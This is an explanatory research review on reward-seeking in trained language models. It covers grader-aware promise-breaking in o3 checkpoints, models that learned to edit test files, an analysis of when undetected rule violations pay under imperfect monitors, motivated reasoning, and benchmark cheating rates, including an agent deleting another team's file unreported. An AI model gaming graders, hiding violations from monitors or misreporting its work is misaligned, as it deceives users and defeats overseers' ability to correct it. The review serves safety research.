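In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then concluded that the grader wouldn't accept an honest report that the task couldn't be completed, because the tests would fail, and it broke the promise without telling the user. A second task, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, gave similar results.

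Before it trained on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate. The big change was the fall to 9 percent, which came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty, even though the leadership in those documents preferred a finished task. Anyone who saw only that fall might have concluded that the model had come to value honesty.

The learner was updating during the o3 run, but these measurements came afterwards and gave the graders no new information. Because the tests changed what the learner believed its trainer wanted, they come closer to measuring its goals than tests on familiar tasks do. However, they compare stages of one run rather than frozen graders with adaptive ones.

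Earlier work had found that explicit reasoning about graders increased over the same run. Højmark and colleagues didn't use such reasoning as their measure because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. The researchers also cite Anthropic, which found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where the model never mentioned grading.

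### Reward hackers and an open model

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had these models and the originals choose between two equivalent ways of building a list. After the training, the average gap in the grader's favour was higher for both models. It rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

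The documents never mentioned editing tests, so this training had apparently taught the models something broader than one trick. The rule of rewarding accepted solutions seems to have stayed the same throughout. If so, a frozen trainer can make a learner more sensitive to what graders reward.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker*, vigji (2026) failed to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents and training settings don't suit it. Their own evidence of an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run.

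### When breaking a rule pays

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) explains why reward training might produce rule-breaking in models that appear to understand the rules. The paper starts from an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that the model had pursued its assigned goal in an unexpected way, without deviating from it.

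Baum analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Breaking a rule pays when

extra task reward > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a violation earns 2 extra points and the penalty for a detected violation is 20. Violations then raise the learner's average score only if the monitor detects fewer than 2/20, or 10 percent, of them. If it detects 5 percent, 100 violations earn 200 extra points and lose 100 to penalties, so training makes violations more common. If it detects 20 percent, the penalties total 400 points and training makes violations rarer. Training has this effect even if the learner never does the calculation.

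The threshold also depends on how hard the task is. If the mission is worth 2 points and an honest attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time, a violation that guarantees success adds only 0.2 points on average, so a 1 percent chance of detection cancels the advantage. If honest attempts never succeed, the violation adds the full 2 points and the threshold is 10 percent again.

In *Fixed or just hidden*, Baum and Hochberg (2026) both argue that training against a monitor can teach a learner to hide violations instead of giving them up. One of Hochberg's alternatives to relying on penalties alone is to reward honest reports that a task can't be solved. In the example, giving 1 point for such a report would halve what the agent gains by cheating on an impossible task and lower the threshold to 5 percent.

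A better detector reduces the expected reward from violations but doesn't necessarily change what the learner values. Imagine one learner that values following the rule and another that values reward. Once detection rises from 5 to 20 percent, neither has any reason to break the rule in training, and they earn the same reward. If they later work under a monitor that they believe detects only 2 percent of violations, only the learner that values reward has a reason to break the rule. Strict enforcement might still build a lasting habit of compliance, especially if it starts before the learner has found out that violations can earn more reward.

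Extra alignment training has a similar weakness. Baum points out that if a learner can tell alignment exercises from ordinary tasks, it can learn to respect safety rules only in the exercises. It might then explain a rule correctly when asked but break it during a mission.

### Reasoning towards the rewarded answer

Baum also argues that reward training can favour motivated reasoning (finding arguments for a convenient conclusion) even when the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning. Training usually gives a single score to everything the model wrote. If the model argues that a rule doesn't apply, breaks it and earns a high score, the update makes both the violation and the argument more likely.

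In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), an AI judge found that motivated reasoning increased on every task as training progressed, and models used it to justify behaviour that contradicted their written principles. *Trilemma* (2026) gives an example from agents that had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that a statement was false, then concluded that making it was "not a lie".

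Agents don't always break rules to please a grader, though. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined 1,016 violations of a rule in the documentation for a task. In 99.1 percent of them, the agent had retrieved text containing the rule. In a smaller sample examined by a judge, 89 percent of the agents that broke the rule had first written it down in their reasoning. The most common reason they gave for overriding it, in 83 percent of cases, was the user's goal. They may have been too eager to help, or they may have used the user's goal as an excuse, and their stated reasons don't show which.

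### Less cheating in the newest models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, found much less cheating in the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though developers have kept scaling up reinforcement learning, which might be expected to increase it. Its test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

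Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, supplies the GPT and Gemini 4 figures in the table. The others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
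| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates among the 20 that Gray Swan tested. This is good evidence that a highly capable model doesn't have to cheat often. It is consistent with the o3 results, because those came from checkpoints without safety training, whereas Gray Swan tested released products.

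The scores are averages, so an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 percent. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

Agents that rarely cheat when working alone might cheat more often in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents built on six frontier models that could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen an empty record.

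### Changed values or better predictions

A model that rarely cheats may value doing the task properly, or may expect graders to penalise cheating. Repeating the promise experiment on o3 after safety training, which Højmark and colleagues didn't do, could help show which. Suppose the trained model almost never broke its promise. If it had merely learned that graders reward honesty, documents saying that graders reward finished tasks should push the rate of broken promises back towards 87 percent, but they should make little difference if it had come to value honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training may often teach models only what graders reward, and cite an earlier study in which such training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

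Researchers could also vary the chance of detection. In the example with a penalty of 20, a learner that maximises reward should start breaking the rule once it believes the chance of detection has fallen from 20 to 5 percent, while one that values the rule should not. The same reasoning applies to removing a penalty altogether. In the Dynalize experiment, the learner apparently went back to writing overlong stories once the penalty for length lapsed. The difficulty with a more capable model is convincing it that the chance of detection has changed.

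In a similar experiment, Vaid labelled the same cheat as either accepted or rejected. A pure reward-seeker should copy accepted cheats and avoid rejected ones. Nearly every agent copied an accepted cheat, but most also copied a rejected one, so much of the effect seems to come from seeing the cheat, whatever its label.

Some cheating may come from a mistaken belief about what the user wants. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models a coding task in which a test contradicted the specification. Two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. The other five cheated in 88 percent of the matching episodes. When the researchers told the models in one sentence which took priority, none cheated in 280 episodes. That sentence may have corrected the models' idea of what the user wanted or of what the grader would check. Giving the user and the grader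 opposite priorities, as Højmark and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations.

Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. A model that was simply doing the task should be much less affected. The lower reward doesn't prove that Fable 5's values were bad, since predicting the grader can also help a model interpret an ambiguous task.

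The same measurements could show whether adaptive trainers produce more reward-seeking than frozen ones. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a frozen grader and one with a grader they correct as exploits appear, and compare the two grader gaps.
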